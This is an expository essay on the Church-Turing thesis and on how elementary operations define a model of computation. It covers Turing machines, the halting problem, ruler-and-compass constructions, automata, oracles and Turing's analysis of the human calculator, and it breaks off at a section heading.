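# The Church-Turing thesis and the elementary operations of a model of computation

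## What does the Church-Turing thesis say?

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute every function that a person could calculate by following fixed instructions with paper and pencil. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently arrived at versions of it and published them in 1936. Both needed it to answer a question that David Hilbert and his group in Göttingen had made famous. Almost every logician accepts the thesis, and textbooks rely on it whenever they conclude that some problem has no algorithm. But it is not an ordinary theorem, because it links an exact mathematical notion to an informal one.

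### The Entscheidungsproblem

First-order logic is the formal language of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over individual objects. The formula ∀x(Fx ∨ ¬Fx), "every x either has the property F or lacks it", is true whatever the objects are and whatever property F stands for. Logicians call such a formula valid. The formula ∃xFx, "some x has the property F", is not valid, because it is true for some choices of F and false for others. In his 1929 doctoral dissertation, Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms and rules of first-order logic suffice to prove every valid formula. Only valid formulas can be proved from them, so a formula is provable exactly when it is valid.

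In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. They called this the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") and considered it the main problem of mathematical logic. Church and Turing asked about provability instead, which is equivalent by Gödel's completeness theorem. Church's *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) describes the problem as finding an "effective method" that determines, for any expression in the notation of a system, whether it is provable in the system.

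Much of mathematics fits this form. If a theory has finitely many first-order axioms and A is their conjunction, then a statement B follows from them exactly when A → B is valid. A decision procedure would answer every such question mechanically. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann spoke in 1921 of a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians leave proving theorems to labourers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Mathematicians could also have used the procedure to test a theory for consistency, by checking whether its axioms prove both a statement and its negation.

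By the early 1930s logicians had procedures for parts of the problem, but none for the whole. For example, they had one for formulas that contain only one-place predicates, such as "x is red", and no relations, such as "x is less than y". John von Neumann suspected that no general procedure existed, but admitted in 1927 that nobody had a clue how to prove this.

The obstacle was that proving no procedure exists requires an exact definition of "procedure", because the proof must cover all procedures, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Proving that one exists doesn't require such a definition, since someone can write the procedure down and other mathematicians can see that it is one. Half of a solution was easy to find. One can generate all proofs one after another and watch for the formula in question. If the formula is provable, it eventually turns up. If it is not, the search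 goes on forever, and the searcher is never justified in stopping to answer "no".

### Effective methods

The informal notion at issue is that of an effective method. "Effective" is a term of art here, and logicians use "mechanical" and "systematic" in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions that a method must meet to count as effective:

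1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of which a finite number of symbols can express.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. It calls for no insight, intuition or ingenuity on the part of the person who carries it out.

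The usual example is the truth-table test from propositional logic, the part of logic that deals only with whole sentences and the words "and", "or", "not" and "if". A formula of propositional logic is a tautology if it is true for every combination of true and false letters. To test ((A → B) → A) → A, a person lists the four ways in which A and B can be true or false and works outwards from the innermost brackets, using the rule that an "if" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In the row where A is true and B is false, A → B is false, so (A → B) → A is true, and the whole formula is true because both of its parts are. The formula is also true in the other three rows, so it is a tautology. A person could do all this without knowing what the symbols mean.

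The words "in principle" matter in the third condition because the notion of an effective method ignores limits of time, patience and paper, as long as the amount needed is finite. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion for thirty letters, but the test still counts as effective.

These conditions are enough to recognise an effective method, but not to prove that no effective method does a certain job, chiefly because "insight" and "ingenuity" have no exact meaning. Church and Turing each replaced the informal notion with an exact one.

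### Functions and Turing machines

Church and Turing both worked with functions. A function on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) assigns each number exactly one number as its value. Yes-or-no questions can also be expressed as functions. For example, the truth-table test computes the function whose value is 1 for a tautology and 0 for any other formula. Once an encoding gives every formula a number, this becomes a function from numbers to numbers. Deciding a question by an effective method then means calculating the values of a function by an effective method.

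Some instructions give an answer only for certain inputs. Suppose the rule is to take a number n, try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first number whose square is n. The search ends at 3 when n is 9, but never ends when n is 10. This rule computes a partial function, meaning a function that may have no value for some inputs. A method for computing a partial function has to finish only on inputs for which the function has a value.

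Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states. Today's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out, adds a special halting state and puts the rest into a table δ. For a state q and a scanned symbol a, an entry

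δ(q, a) = (b, D, q′)

means: replace a by b, move one square in direction D (left or right), and go into state q′. The tape has no end, but the table is finite, and the table is the whole of the program. The state, the contents of the tape and the position of the scanned square together make up the configuration, which fixes everything that happens afterwards. Turing arrived at this short list of steps by considering what a person does when calculating on paper.

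The following table adds 1 to any number in binary notation. The machine starts in the state "seek" on the leftmost digit.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | halt |

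On the input 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine passes through nine configurations.

| Steps taken | Tape | Scanned square | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | first digit, 1 | seek |
| 1 | 1011 | second digit, 0 | seek |
| 2 | 1011 | third digit, 1 | seek |
| 3 | 1011 | fourth digit, 1 | seek |
| 4 | 1011 | blank after the digits | seek |
| 5 | 1011 | fourth digit, 1 | carry |
| 6 | 1010 | third digit, 1 | carry |
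| 7 | 1000 | second digit, 0 | carry |
| 8 | 1100 | first digit, 1 | halt |

The tape ends up holding 1100, which is twelve in binary. The first five steps only find the right-hand end of the number. The machine then carries, much as one does with nines in decimal addition. Moving left, it turns each 1 into 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1. If the number consists entirely of 1s, the carry goes past the left-hand end and the last rule writes a new 1 there. The rules in the table only manipulate symbols, and they amount to adding 1 only when those symbols are read as a binary number.

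### The statements of 1936

*An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) proposes a definition to replace the "somewhat vague intuitive notion" of effective calculability. It defines an effectively calculable function of positive integers as a recursive function, which is one built from very simple arithmetical functions by a few fixed operations. It also gives a second definition using the lambda calculus, a system whose only computing step is to substitute an argument into a function, and cites proofs that the two definitions cover the same functions.

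Turing's paper is ostensibly about real numbers. He calls a number computable if a machine can keep writing out its digits for ever, as it can for π and for every fraction. The definition extends easily to functions, since the digits of π give a function whose value at n is the nth digit. Turing wrote of his machines' operations: "It is my contention that these operations include all those" that go into computing a number. In 1936 a computer was a person employed to do sums, so Turing was claiming that his machines can work out whatever such a person can work out by an effective method. He learned of Church's proposal while preparing the paper for print and added an appendix, dated August 1936, outlining a proof that his notion and Church's agree.

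The converse claim is that every function a Turing machine computes can be calculated by an effective method. This direction is easier to justify, because a machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with enough paper can follow without any insight. Church said the same of his recursive functions, but noted a possible objection in a footnote. His algorithm for a recursive function is to derive equations until the one that gives the required value appears, and a reader might object that this is effective only if there is a constructive proof that the equation will appear. Church left it to the reader to decide what counts as constructive. The objection has little force under the four conditions above, because they require the method to finish but don't require that anyone be able to prove it will.

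The hard direction drew an immediate objection from Emil Post, an American logician who published a model almost identical to Turing's in the same year. Post regarded Church's identification as a "working hypothesis", and wrote that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Unlike a stipulated definition, the claim could be false, since one function with an effective method and no Turing machine would refute it. Church's own text supports Post here. Church argued at some length that his definition fits the intuitive notion, "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for such a choice, and a pure stipulation would have needed no such argument. Turing conceded more openly that all arguments for his claim were bound to be "appeals to intuition", and "for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

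The word "thesis" came later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church's student Stephen Kleene introduced the name "Church's thesis" in 1952 and seems also to have been the first to write "Church-Turing thesis", in 1967. The name fits Post's view better than Church's. Some authors use the name only for the hard direction, and others include both directions. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) includes both, stating that the partial functions over the natural numbers that people can effectively compute are exactly those that Turing machines can compute.

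Boker and Dershowitz also point out that the thesis is extensional, which means that it concerns which functions are computable, not how anyone computes them. For example, one can test whether a formula is a tautology with a truth table, or with a method due to Hilbert and Paul Bernays that rewrites the formula step by step into a standard form from which one can read off the answer. The two methods share hardly any steps, but they compute the same function, and the thesis requires only that some Turing machine compute it too. The thesis does not imply that the machine works as fast as the person, or that a person's thinking resembles the machine's table. The arguments for the thesis, however, do depend on how people calculate, because there is no other way to survey everything that people could calculate. Whether some physical device could compute anything that a person with paper and pencil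 could not is a separate question, which neither Church nor Turing was addressing in 1936.

### The universal machine

A Turing machine's table is finite, so it can be written on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing wrote state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C, with the blank as symbol 0. He added letters for the moves and put semicolons between the rules. For example, if "carry" is state 2, and the digits 0 and 1 are symbols 1 and 2, then the rule "in carry, on 1, write 0, move left, stay in carry" becomes DAADCCDCLDAA. Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit from 1 to 7 turns the whole table into one long number, called a description number. Turing's paper gives a 47-digit description number for a machine that prints 010101... forever.

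Turing then constructed a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a description of some machine M, followed by a record of M's current configuration. The universal machine reads M's state and scanned symbol from the record, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, writes out the next configuration according to that rule, and repeats the process. These steps require only marking, comparing and copying strings of symbols. The universal machine's table stays the same however large M's table is, because the details of M are on the tape. If the thesis is true, this one machine can carry out every effective method.

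### A problem that no Turing machine solves

Once machines have descriptions, a question about one machine can be given as input to another. The halting problem is to determine, from the description of a machine and an input, whether that machine ever halts on that input. The universal machine can run the described machine and report if it halts, but if the described machine runs forever, so does the universal machine, and it never gives an answer.

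No Turing machine can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine halts on that input. Suppose there were such a machine H, which always halts with the right answer, "yes" or "no", when given a machine's description p and an input x. We could then use H's table to build a machine Q that takes a description p, makes a second copy of it, and finds out whether the machine it describes halts on input p. If the answer is "yes", Q moves right for ever. If the answer is "no", Q halts. Since Q is a Turing machine, it has a description, q. When Q runs on q, it halts exactly if H answers "no" for the description q and the input q. Since H is always right, it gives that answer exactly if Q does not halt on q. So Q halts on q exactly if it does not halt on q, which is a contradiction, and therefore H cannot exist.

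Turing's paper does not prove that the halting problem is undecidable, although many books credit it with this theorem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper, whose machines are meant to print digits forever. They find the familiar argument in Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that a nearly identical problem is unsolvable.

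Turing's own argument began with the question of whether a given machine prints digits for ever. Suppose that a machine D could decide this. One could then build a machine that goes through the description numbers in order, uses D to discard those whose machines print only finitely many digits, and calculates and prints the nth digit of the nth remaining machine's output. Each stage ends, so the new machine prints for ever and must itself be one of the remaining machines, say the rth. When it reaches its own number, its instructions are to calculate the first r digits of its own output and print the last of them. It never gets that digit, so it prints only finitely many digits. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist.

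Turing then showed that no machine can decide whether any given machine ever prints the symbol 0. Suppose one could. Given a machine M, consider the variants of M that print some other mark in place of the first 0, the first two 0s, and so on. A second machine could test M and these variants one by one, and print a 0 only on finding one that never prints 0. Applying the decision machine to this second machine would determine whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together would determine whether M prints digits for ever, which no machine can decide. The printing question is very close to the halting problem, because a machine can print a special symbol just before it halts.

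Turing then returned to Hilbert's problem of deciding which formulas of first-order logic are provable. For each machine M, he wrote down a first-order formula that means, roughly, "if a machine starts on a blank tape and obeys M's rules, then at some stage a 0 stands on some square". He showed that the formula is provable if and only if M does at some stage print 0. A Turing machine that could decide provability could therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, which no Turing machine can do. So no Turing machine decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Church had reached the corresponding result for recursive functions a few months earlier.

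### What the thesis adds

Everything in the proofs just given is ordinary mathematics, and none of it depends on the thesis. But Hilbert and Ackermann had not asked for a Turing machine. They had asked for a procedure, and the argument needs one more premise to reach their question:

- If an effective method decides which formulas are provable, then some Turing machine decides it.
- No Turing machine decides it.
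- Therefore no effective method decides it.

The first line is an instance of the thesis in its hard direction. Turing acknowledged that he relied on it. He wrote that he had been treating "there is a general process" as equivalent to "there is a machine", and that this was legitimate only if he could justify his definition of "computable". Church likewise described the Entscheidungsproblem as unsolvable "on the basis of this definition".

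Mathematicians also use the thesis to save labour. They often describe a procedure in plain words and conclude "by Church's thesis" that a Turing machine computes the function, without writing out the machine's table. The thesis is dispensable here, since anyone who doubts the conclusion can write the table. But a proof that no effective method exists needs the thesis, because there is no table to write instead. If somebody produced a method that met the four conditions and decided provability, Turing's theorem about his machines would still be true, but it would no longer answer Hilbert and Ackermann's question. Whether that could happen depends on whether a person with paper and pencil can do anything that cannot be broken down into reading, writing and moving one square at a time.

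## Why do the elementary operations define a model of computation?

The elementary operations of a Turing machine are reading, writing and moving one square. The machine performs each in one step, and the theory does not break them down further. Every model of computation has a list of elementary operations, a set of configurations on which they act, and a rule for combining them into programs. The rule affects what a model can compute. A model whose loops must run a number of times fixed in advance computes fewer functions than one whose loops can run until some condition holds. But most models have much the same rule, which allows sequence, branching and repetition, and they differ mainly in what they treat as a single step.

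### A formal definition

*Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026), a paper on the foundations of computer science, formalizes this description. It defines a model of computation as a space X of configurations and a set I of instructions. Each instruction acts on X as a partial function, so it either takes a configuration to another configuration or is undefined there.

A program is a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with one instruction, one node is the start, and another is the end. A computation begins at the start node with some configuration. At each step it follows an arrow whose instruction is defined at the current configuration, and applies that instruction. If it reaches the end node, the current configuration is the result. For the Church-Turing thesis, the graph must also be finite, like a Turing machine's table. Otherwise it could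 have a separate branch for every possible input, with the answer built into that branch, and so could compute any function.

For the one-tape Turing machine, X is the set of all possible tapes. A tape is a sequence of the symbols 0, 1 and ⋆ (for a blank), infinite in both directions, with only finitely many non-blank squares. The scanned square is always square 0, and moving shifts the whole tape. There are eight instructions: "right", "left", three for writing (one for each symbol) and three for reading. "Read 1" leaves the tape unchanged if the scanned square holds a 1, and is undefined otherwise. A program can therefore follow an arrow labelled "read 1" only when the scanned square holds a 1, and it branches where several reading arrows leave the same node.

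The nodes replace Turing's states. Seiller's configurations leave the state out, so it takes both the tape and the current node to determine how the computation continues. The rule "in carry, on 1, write 0, move left, stay in carry", from the machine that adds 1 to a binary number, becomes a loop of three arrows: "read 1", "write 0" and "left". One step in the table is now three, so the eight steps that turned 1011 into 1100 become 24. The machine does the same thing in both cases, and neither count is more correct.

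Seiller's earlier dissertation, *Mathematical Informatics* (2024), explains why the definition specifies a set of instructions. A Turing machine can move two squares to the right, but this takes two steps. If the definition included only the operations that a machine can carry out in any number of steps, it would not distinguish a single step from a sequence of steps.

The dissertation also explains why reading has to be on the list. Earlier versions of Seiller's definition let a program restrict any instruction to any part of the space X. A program could then branch on whether the tape holds a number n such that the nth Turing machine halts on input n. This would solve an undecidable problem in one step, even though the machine would still only write and move. So a list of elementary operations has to include the tests a program may perform on a configuration, as well as the changes it may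 make.

### Ruler and compass

Greek geometers worked with a fixed list of elementary operations more than two thousand years before Turing. A configuration is a drawing of finitely many points, lines and circles. The permitted steps are to draw the line through two points, to draw the circle centered at one point that passes through another, and to mark the points where lines and circles meet. The ruler used to draw the lines has no marks, so it cannot be used to measure lengths.

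If the drawing starts with two points a distance 1 apart, the lengths that one can construct are exactly those obtainable from 1 by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking square roots. Each of these operations has a construction. Two lengths are added by laying them end to end. Multiplication and division use similar triangles. To find √a, one draws a semicircle whose diameter consists of a piece of length a and a piece of length 1, then draws a perpendicular from the point where the pieces meet up to the semicircle. By similar triangles, the perpendicular's length h satisfies h/a = 1/h, so h² = a.

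Nothing else is constructible, because in coordinates a line has a first-degree equation and a circle has a second-degree equation. Finding where two of them meet requires at worst solving a quadratic equation, and the quadratic formula uses only arithmetic and a square root.

This answers an old question, which was whether one can divide any given angle into three equal parts. An angle of 60 degrees is easy to construct, since it is the corner of an equilateral triangle. Trisecting it would produce an angle of 20 degrees, and with it the length x = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20° and cos 60° = 1/2, gives

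8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle. For this angle, it is enough to show that no root of the equation can be reached from 1 by arithmetic and square roots. Suppose some root can be, and choose one that takes the fewest successive square roots. If the last of these is √c, the root has the form a + b√c, where a, b and c need only the earlier square roots. Then a − b√c is also a root, because when a + b√c is substituted into the equation, the terms with √c and the terms without it must each add up to 0. The three roots of the equation add up to 0, since it has no x² term, so the third root is −2a. But −2a takes fewer square roots than the chosen root, which is a contradiction. The chosen root therefore needs no square roots and must be a fraction. In lowest terms, its numerator must divide 1 and its denominator must divide 8. That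 leaves ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them solves the equation.

Trisection becomes possible with two marks on the ruler, by a construction that goes back to Archimedes. Let the angle have its corner at B, and let A be a point on one arm. Draw the circle around B through A, extend the other arm backwards beyond B, and mark the distance AB on the ruler. Keeping the ruler's edge on A, slide and turn it until one mark lies on the circle, at C, and the other lies on the extended line, at D, with C between A and D. The lengths CD, BC and AB are then equal. Let d be the angle at D. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angle at B is also d and its exterior angle at C is 2d. Triangle ABC also has two equal sides, so its angle at A is 2d. The original angle is the exterior angle at B of the large triangle ABD, so it equals 2d + d = 3d, and d is a third of it.

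Sliding the marked ruler until both marks fall into place is a definite action, but it is not one of the permitted steps. Wantzel's theorem applies only to those steps, so the marked ruler does not contradict it.

Other changes to the tools do not affect what can be constructed. Euclid's compass closes when it leaves the paper, so it cannot carry a distance as a modern compass can. But the second proposition of Euclid's *Elements* shows how to copy a distance with this compass and a ruler. The modern compass therefore saves steps but adds no constructible lengths. Georg Mohr and Lorenzo Mascheroni independently showed that a compass alone can construct every point that a ruler and compass can construct together.

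### Two versions of Euclid's algorithm

The *Elements* also contains a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Any number that divides both x and y also divides x − y, and any number that divides both x − y and y also divides x, so replacing the larger number x with x − y doesn't change the greatest common divisor. Subtracting y repeatedly until the result is smaller than y gives the remainder of x divided by y. The method then repeats with y and the remainder, and ends when the remainder is 0.

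Seiller compares two ways of writing this down. One has "take the remainder" as an elementary operation, and the other has only "subtract". For 1071 and 462 they proceed as follows.

| Pair of numbers | Remainder | Results of the successive subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1071 and 462 | 147 | 609, 147 |
| 462 and 147 | 21 | 315, 168, 21 |
| 147 and 21 | 0 | 126, 105, 84, 63, 42, 21, 0 |

Both computations give 21, but the one with remainders takes 3 arithmetic operations and the one with subtractions takes 12. The gap is much wider for the numbers 1,000,000 and 1, where one remainder replaces a million subtractions.

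Seiller treats the subtraction and remainder versions as different but related algorithms. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, because its inner loop is one way of computing a remainder. The converse is false, since a program might find remainders by long division instead. The subtraction version is therefore a more detailed description that fits fewer programs. A description's level of detail depends on which operations it leaves unexplained.

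The same program can also act on different configurations. As Seiller notes, Euclid gives his algorithm for whole numbers in Book VII and for magnitudes, such as line segments, in Book X. The algorithm always ends on whole numbers, but it never ends on the side and diagonal of a square, because no length fits a whole number of times into both. The same instructions therefore compute only a partial function on segments.

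### Taking operations away from a Turing machine

The tools of geometry show the effect of adding an operation. We can also remove operations from a Turing machine and see what it can no longer do. A convenient test is to decide whether a string has the form aⁿbⁿ, which means some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For example, aaabbb has this form, but aaabb does not.

A Turing machine can check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's by crossing off one a and one b at a time. If the machine cannot write and reads its input only once, from left to right, it is a finite automaton, and its only memory is its state. If it has k states, there must be two different numbers i and j, both between 1 and k + 1, such that it is in the same state after reading i a's as after reading j a's, because there are more numbers in that range than states.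 It therefore gives the same answer for i a's followed by i b's, which has the right form, as for j a's followed by i b's, which does not. So no finite automaton can perform this check correctly for every string.

Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved in 1959 that letting the automaton move left as well does not help. It can then reread the a's as often as its program requires, but it cannot mark them. The block of a's affects the rest of the computation only through the state in which the machine leaves it, if it leaves at all, after entering in a given state. A table can list this outcome for each entry state, and a machine with finitely many states has only finitely many possible tables. Two blocks of different lengths must therefore share a table, and the earlier argument still applies.

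The next model gives the automaton a stack, a pile of symbols where only the top one is accessible. The new elementary operations are putting a symbol on the stack, reading the top symbol, and removing it. A program can now add a symbol to the stack for every a and remove one for every b. The string has the right form if the letters are in order and the stack becomes empty exactly when the input ends.

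This method fails for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where three blocks must have equal length, because checking the b's uses up the counters that the program would need for the c's. Another program might avoid this problem, so the proof uses the pumping lemma for context-free languages. If a machine with one stack, reading its input once from left to right, accepts exactly the strings in some set, then every sufficiently long string in the set contains two pieces, close together and not both empty, that one can repeat the same number of times without leaving the set. When n is large, two pieces that are close together cannot include both an a and a c. Repeating them therefore increases the count of at least one letter while leaving another unchanged, so the blocks no longer have equal length.

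The restriction to a single reading matters because a stack machine that can move both ways along the input, like those in Seiller's dissertation, can check the b's against the a's, return to the first b, and then check the c's against the b's. The operation "move left" therefore extends what a machine with a stack can compute, although it adds nothing to what a finite automaton can compute.

A second stack restores the full power of a Turing machine, even if the machine reads its input only once. The machine first copies the input onto the stacks. The left-hand stack then holds the part of the tape to the left of the scanned square, with the nearest symbol on top. The right-hand stack holds the scanned square and everything to its right. To move right, the machine transfers the top symbol of the right-hand stack to the left-hand one. To write, it replaces the top symbol of the right-hand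 stack. Whenever a stack is empty, the machine supplies a blank.

| Operations besides reading the input | Decides aⁿbⁿ | Decides aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Matches a Turing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | no | no | no |
| Move right and left | no | no | no |
| Move right, one stack | yes | no | no |
| Move right and left, one stack | yes | yes | no |
| Move right, two stacks | yes | yes | yes |

### What a new operation adds

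These cases suggest a general test. If a program of a model can already perform an operation, then adding that operation to the model as an elementary one does not change which functions the model computes. The proof uses a construction that Seiller calls glueing. In any program of the extended model, glueing replaces each arrow that carries the new operation with a copy of the program that performs it, joining the copy's start and end to the nodes where the arrow began and ended. The resulting program computes the same function using only the old operations, though it may take many more steps, as when a loop of subtractions replaces a remainder.

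If the new operation instead computes a function that no program of the model could compute before, the class of computable functions grows, because a program with a single arrow now computes that function.

Some operations need more care because they change the configuration in the middle of a computation without returning the value of any function. For example, no program for a one-way finite automaton can move left. Adding this operation does not let such automata decide any new sets of strings, but Rabin and Scott needed a separate proof to show this.

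Computer scientists call a model Turing-complete if it can compute every function that a Turing machine can. Many different models have this property because, once a model can do what a Turing machine does, adding operations that a Turing machine could carry out doesn't change which functions it computes. In a seminar talk, Seiller (2024) complained that comparing models this way considers only what they compute, and ignores how they compute it and what resources they use. This is true, but it is the right comparison for the Church-Turing thesis, which is only about which functions are computable.

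### Oracles

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) considered what would happen if a machine had an operation that no Turing machine can perform. He was concerned with what he called number-theoretic theorems, which are statements of the form "for every natural number x there is a natural number y such that φ(x, y) = 0", where φ is a particularly simple kind of function. His examples included Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both unproved at the time. He showed that every such statement is equivalent to the statement that some particular Turing machine prints digits for ever. Since no Turing machine can decide whether any given machine does so, none can decide which number-theoretic statements are true.

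Turing then imagined "some unspecified means" of deciding them, "a kind of oracle as it were". He said nothing about how it works except that it cannot be a machine. An o-machine is a Turing machine that has the oracle as "one of its fundamental processes". Its table is ordinary except that it has no entry for one special state. When the machine enters that state with a statement marked on its tape, it next enters one of two other states, depending on whether the statement is true. In Seiller's terms, the oracle adds two reading instructions to the model, one defined only when the marked statement is true and the other only when it is false.

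Today's textbooks usually use the halting problem as their example. Let h(p, x) be 1 if the ordinary Turing machine with description p halts on input x, and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine computes h. A machine with h as an added operation solves the halting problem for ordinary machines in one step.

A machine with an oracle h for the halting problem of ordinary machines still cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. Oracle machines have finite tables, some of whose entries call the oracle, so they have descriptions just as ordinary machines do. Suppose that one of them, H, always correctly determined whether a given oracle machine halts on a given input. Then H's table could be used, as in the proof for ordinary machines, to build an oracle machine Q that halts on its own description exactly if it does not halt on it. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Consulting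 h directly does not help, because h covers only ordinary machines and Q is an oracle machine.

The proof carries over whatever the elementary operations do, because it requires only that programs have finite descriptions, that other programs can take these descriptions as input, and that programs can copy, branch and loop. Turing remarked that his 1936 argument "may be taken over directly" to show that no o-machine can determine, for every o-machine, whether it prints digits for ever. A second oracle could decide halting for machines with the first, but machines with both oracles would have an undecidable halting problem of their own, and so on without end.

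Logicians use oracles to compare functions that are not computable. They call a function g computable relative to f if some Turing machine with f as an added operation computes g. If f is computable, then so is g, by the test above. If f is not computable, the relation shows which functions f would make computable. For example, h is not enough to decide whether a machine prints digits for ever. With h, one can decide for each n whether the machine ever prints an nth digit, but confirming this for every n would take infinitely many questions, and no other use of h avoids the problem. Turing's own oracle is therefore stronger than a halting oracle. Uncomputable functions do not all fall on a single scale. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found two problems, neither of which is decidable relative to the other. For both problems, as for provability in first-order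 logic, a search eventually confirms every "yes".

Oracle machines compute functions that Turing machines cannot, but they are not counterexamples to the Church-Turing thesis, because a person with paper and pencil has no oracle to consult. Calculemus' *Alan Turing*, an article on Turing's work, goes further and denies that the oracle is on a par with primitive operations such as reading a single symbol. This is right about effective methods but wrong about the formal definition of a model, since Turing listed the oracle among the machine's fundamental processes and mathematically it is a step like any other. Seiller describes the definition of a model as in some way "maximal" and leaves it to others to add restrictions. The definition allows oracles, as well as machines that add and multiply real numbers exactly in one step. Gurevich's postulates for algorithms are one attempt to say which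 operations to exclude. Turing's own list of 1936 had to cover everything that a person with paper and pencil can do. Otherwise his proof would not have settled Hilbert's question, just as Wantzel's proof does not apply to anyone with a marked ruler.

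## How did Turing choose his elementary operations?

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) defended his list of operations by analysing what a person does when calculating on paper. He broke this work into steps "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided", and argued that a machine that only reads, writes and moves can reproduce each of them.

Turing's paper also gives two other kinds of argument for the thesis. Turing showed that a second definition of computability, based on provability in formal logic, covers the same numbers. He also listed large classes of numbers that his machines can compute, including π, e and all real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Gurevich (2012), in *Foundational Analyses of Computation*, considers these arguments important but insufficient, because similar arguments could be made for other reasonable classes of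 numbers. His example is the primitive recursive real numbers, whose digits come from programs that fix in advance how often each loop runs. These numbers also include π and e but leave out some numbers that a person could calculate. The case for the thesis therefore depends on Turing's analysis of the human calculator.

### What the calculator does

Turing's calculator is a person who writes symbols on squared paper, as in "a child's arithmetic book". When adding 478 and 356, the calculator looks at two digits in each column, remembers whether there is a carry, writes one digit of the answer and moves left. According to Turing, what the calculator does at any moment depends only on the symbols in view and the calculator's "state of mind". In this example, the state of mind is little more than "carry 1" or "no carry".

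Turing replaced the sheet of paper with a tape one square high. The addition fits on a tape if we write it column by column, as 4, 3, blank, 7, 5, blank, 8, 6, blank. Each group of three squares then holds one column of the sum, with an empty square for the answer.

Turing allowed the calculator only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ "to an arbitrarily small extent", and nobody could tell them apart. To make this precise, a footnote defines a symbol as the set of points that ink covers in a square with sides of length 1. The distance between two symbols is the work needed to turn one into the other, where moving one unit of area of ink one unit of distance takes one unit of work. An unlimited supply of ink outside the square makes up any shortage.

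Turing stated without proof that these symbols form a "conditionally compact" space, which implies that any infinite collection of them contains two that are as close together as one likes. If one cuts the square into small cells and records roughly how much ink each contains, there are only finitely many possible records, so two of the infinitely many symbols must share one. Turning one of these symbols into the other only requires moving ink short distances within cells and adding or removing a little. Smaller cells and more exact records guarantee a pair as close together as one likes.

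An infinite alphabet would undermine the thesis, just as an infinite program would. With a separate symbol and rule for every number, the calculator could compute any function in a single step. A finite alphabet is hardly a restriction, because sequences of symbols can take the place of new ones, as the digits 1 and 7 do in "17".

Long sequences, however, are harder to read than single symbols. Turing observed that nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of sixteen 9s and a row of fifteen 9s are the same. He therefore assumed a bound B on the number of squares the calculator can observe at one moment. To see more, the calculator must look more than once. For the addition, B = 3 is enough, since the calculator needs to see two digits and the square for the answer.

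Turing also limited the calculator to finitely many states of mind. He gave the same reason as for symbols, that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the calculator would confuse them. This argument is less convincing for states of mind, because Turing defined a distance between symbols but not between states of mind. His other, better reason is that a calculator can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more on the tape, as people do when they note down a carry instead of remembering it.

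The remaining restrictions limit what can change in one step. The calculator can alter at most one symbol, which must be on an observed square, so a larger change takes several steps. The calculator can also start observing a new square, but only one it can recognise immediately. Turing took this to mean a square within some fixed distance L of a square it was already observing.

This leaves two kinds of simple operation. The calculator either changes the symbol on one observed square or shifts from observing one square to observing another nearby. The calculator's state of mind may also change in either case. Each column of the addition takes four such operations. The four for the column with 8 and 6 are as follows.

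| Observed symbols | State of mind | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, blank | no carry, ready to write | write 4 on the blank square |
| 8, 6, 4 | carry 1, first square to move | move attention from the 8 to the 7 |
| 7, 6, 4 | carry 1, second square to move | move attention from the 6 to the 5 |
| 7, 5, 4 | carry 1, third square to move | move attention from the 4 to the blank after the 5 |

Each move covers three squares, so L = 3. After twelve operations the answer squares hold 8, 3 and 4. The calculator needs eight states of mind, one for each combination of carry and next operation, and a ninth for stopping.

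### The machine with bounds B and L

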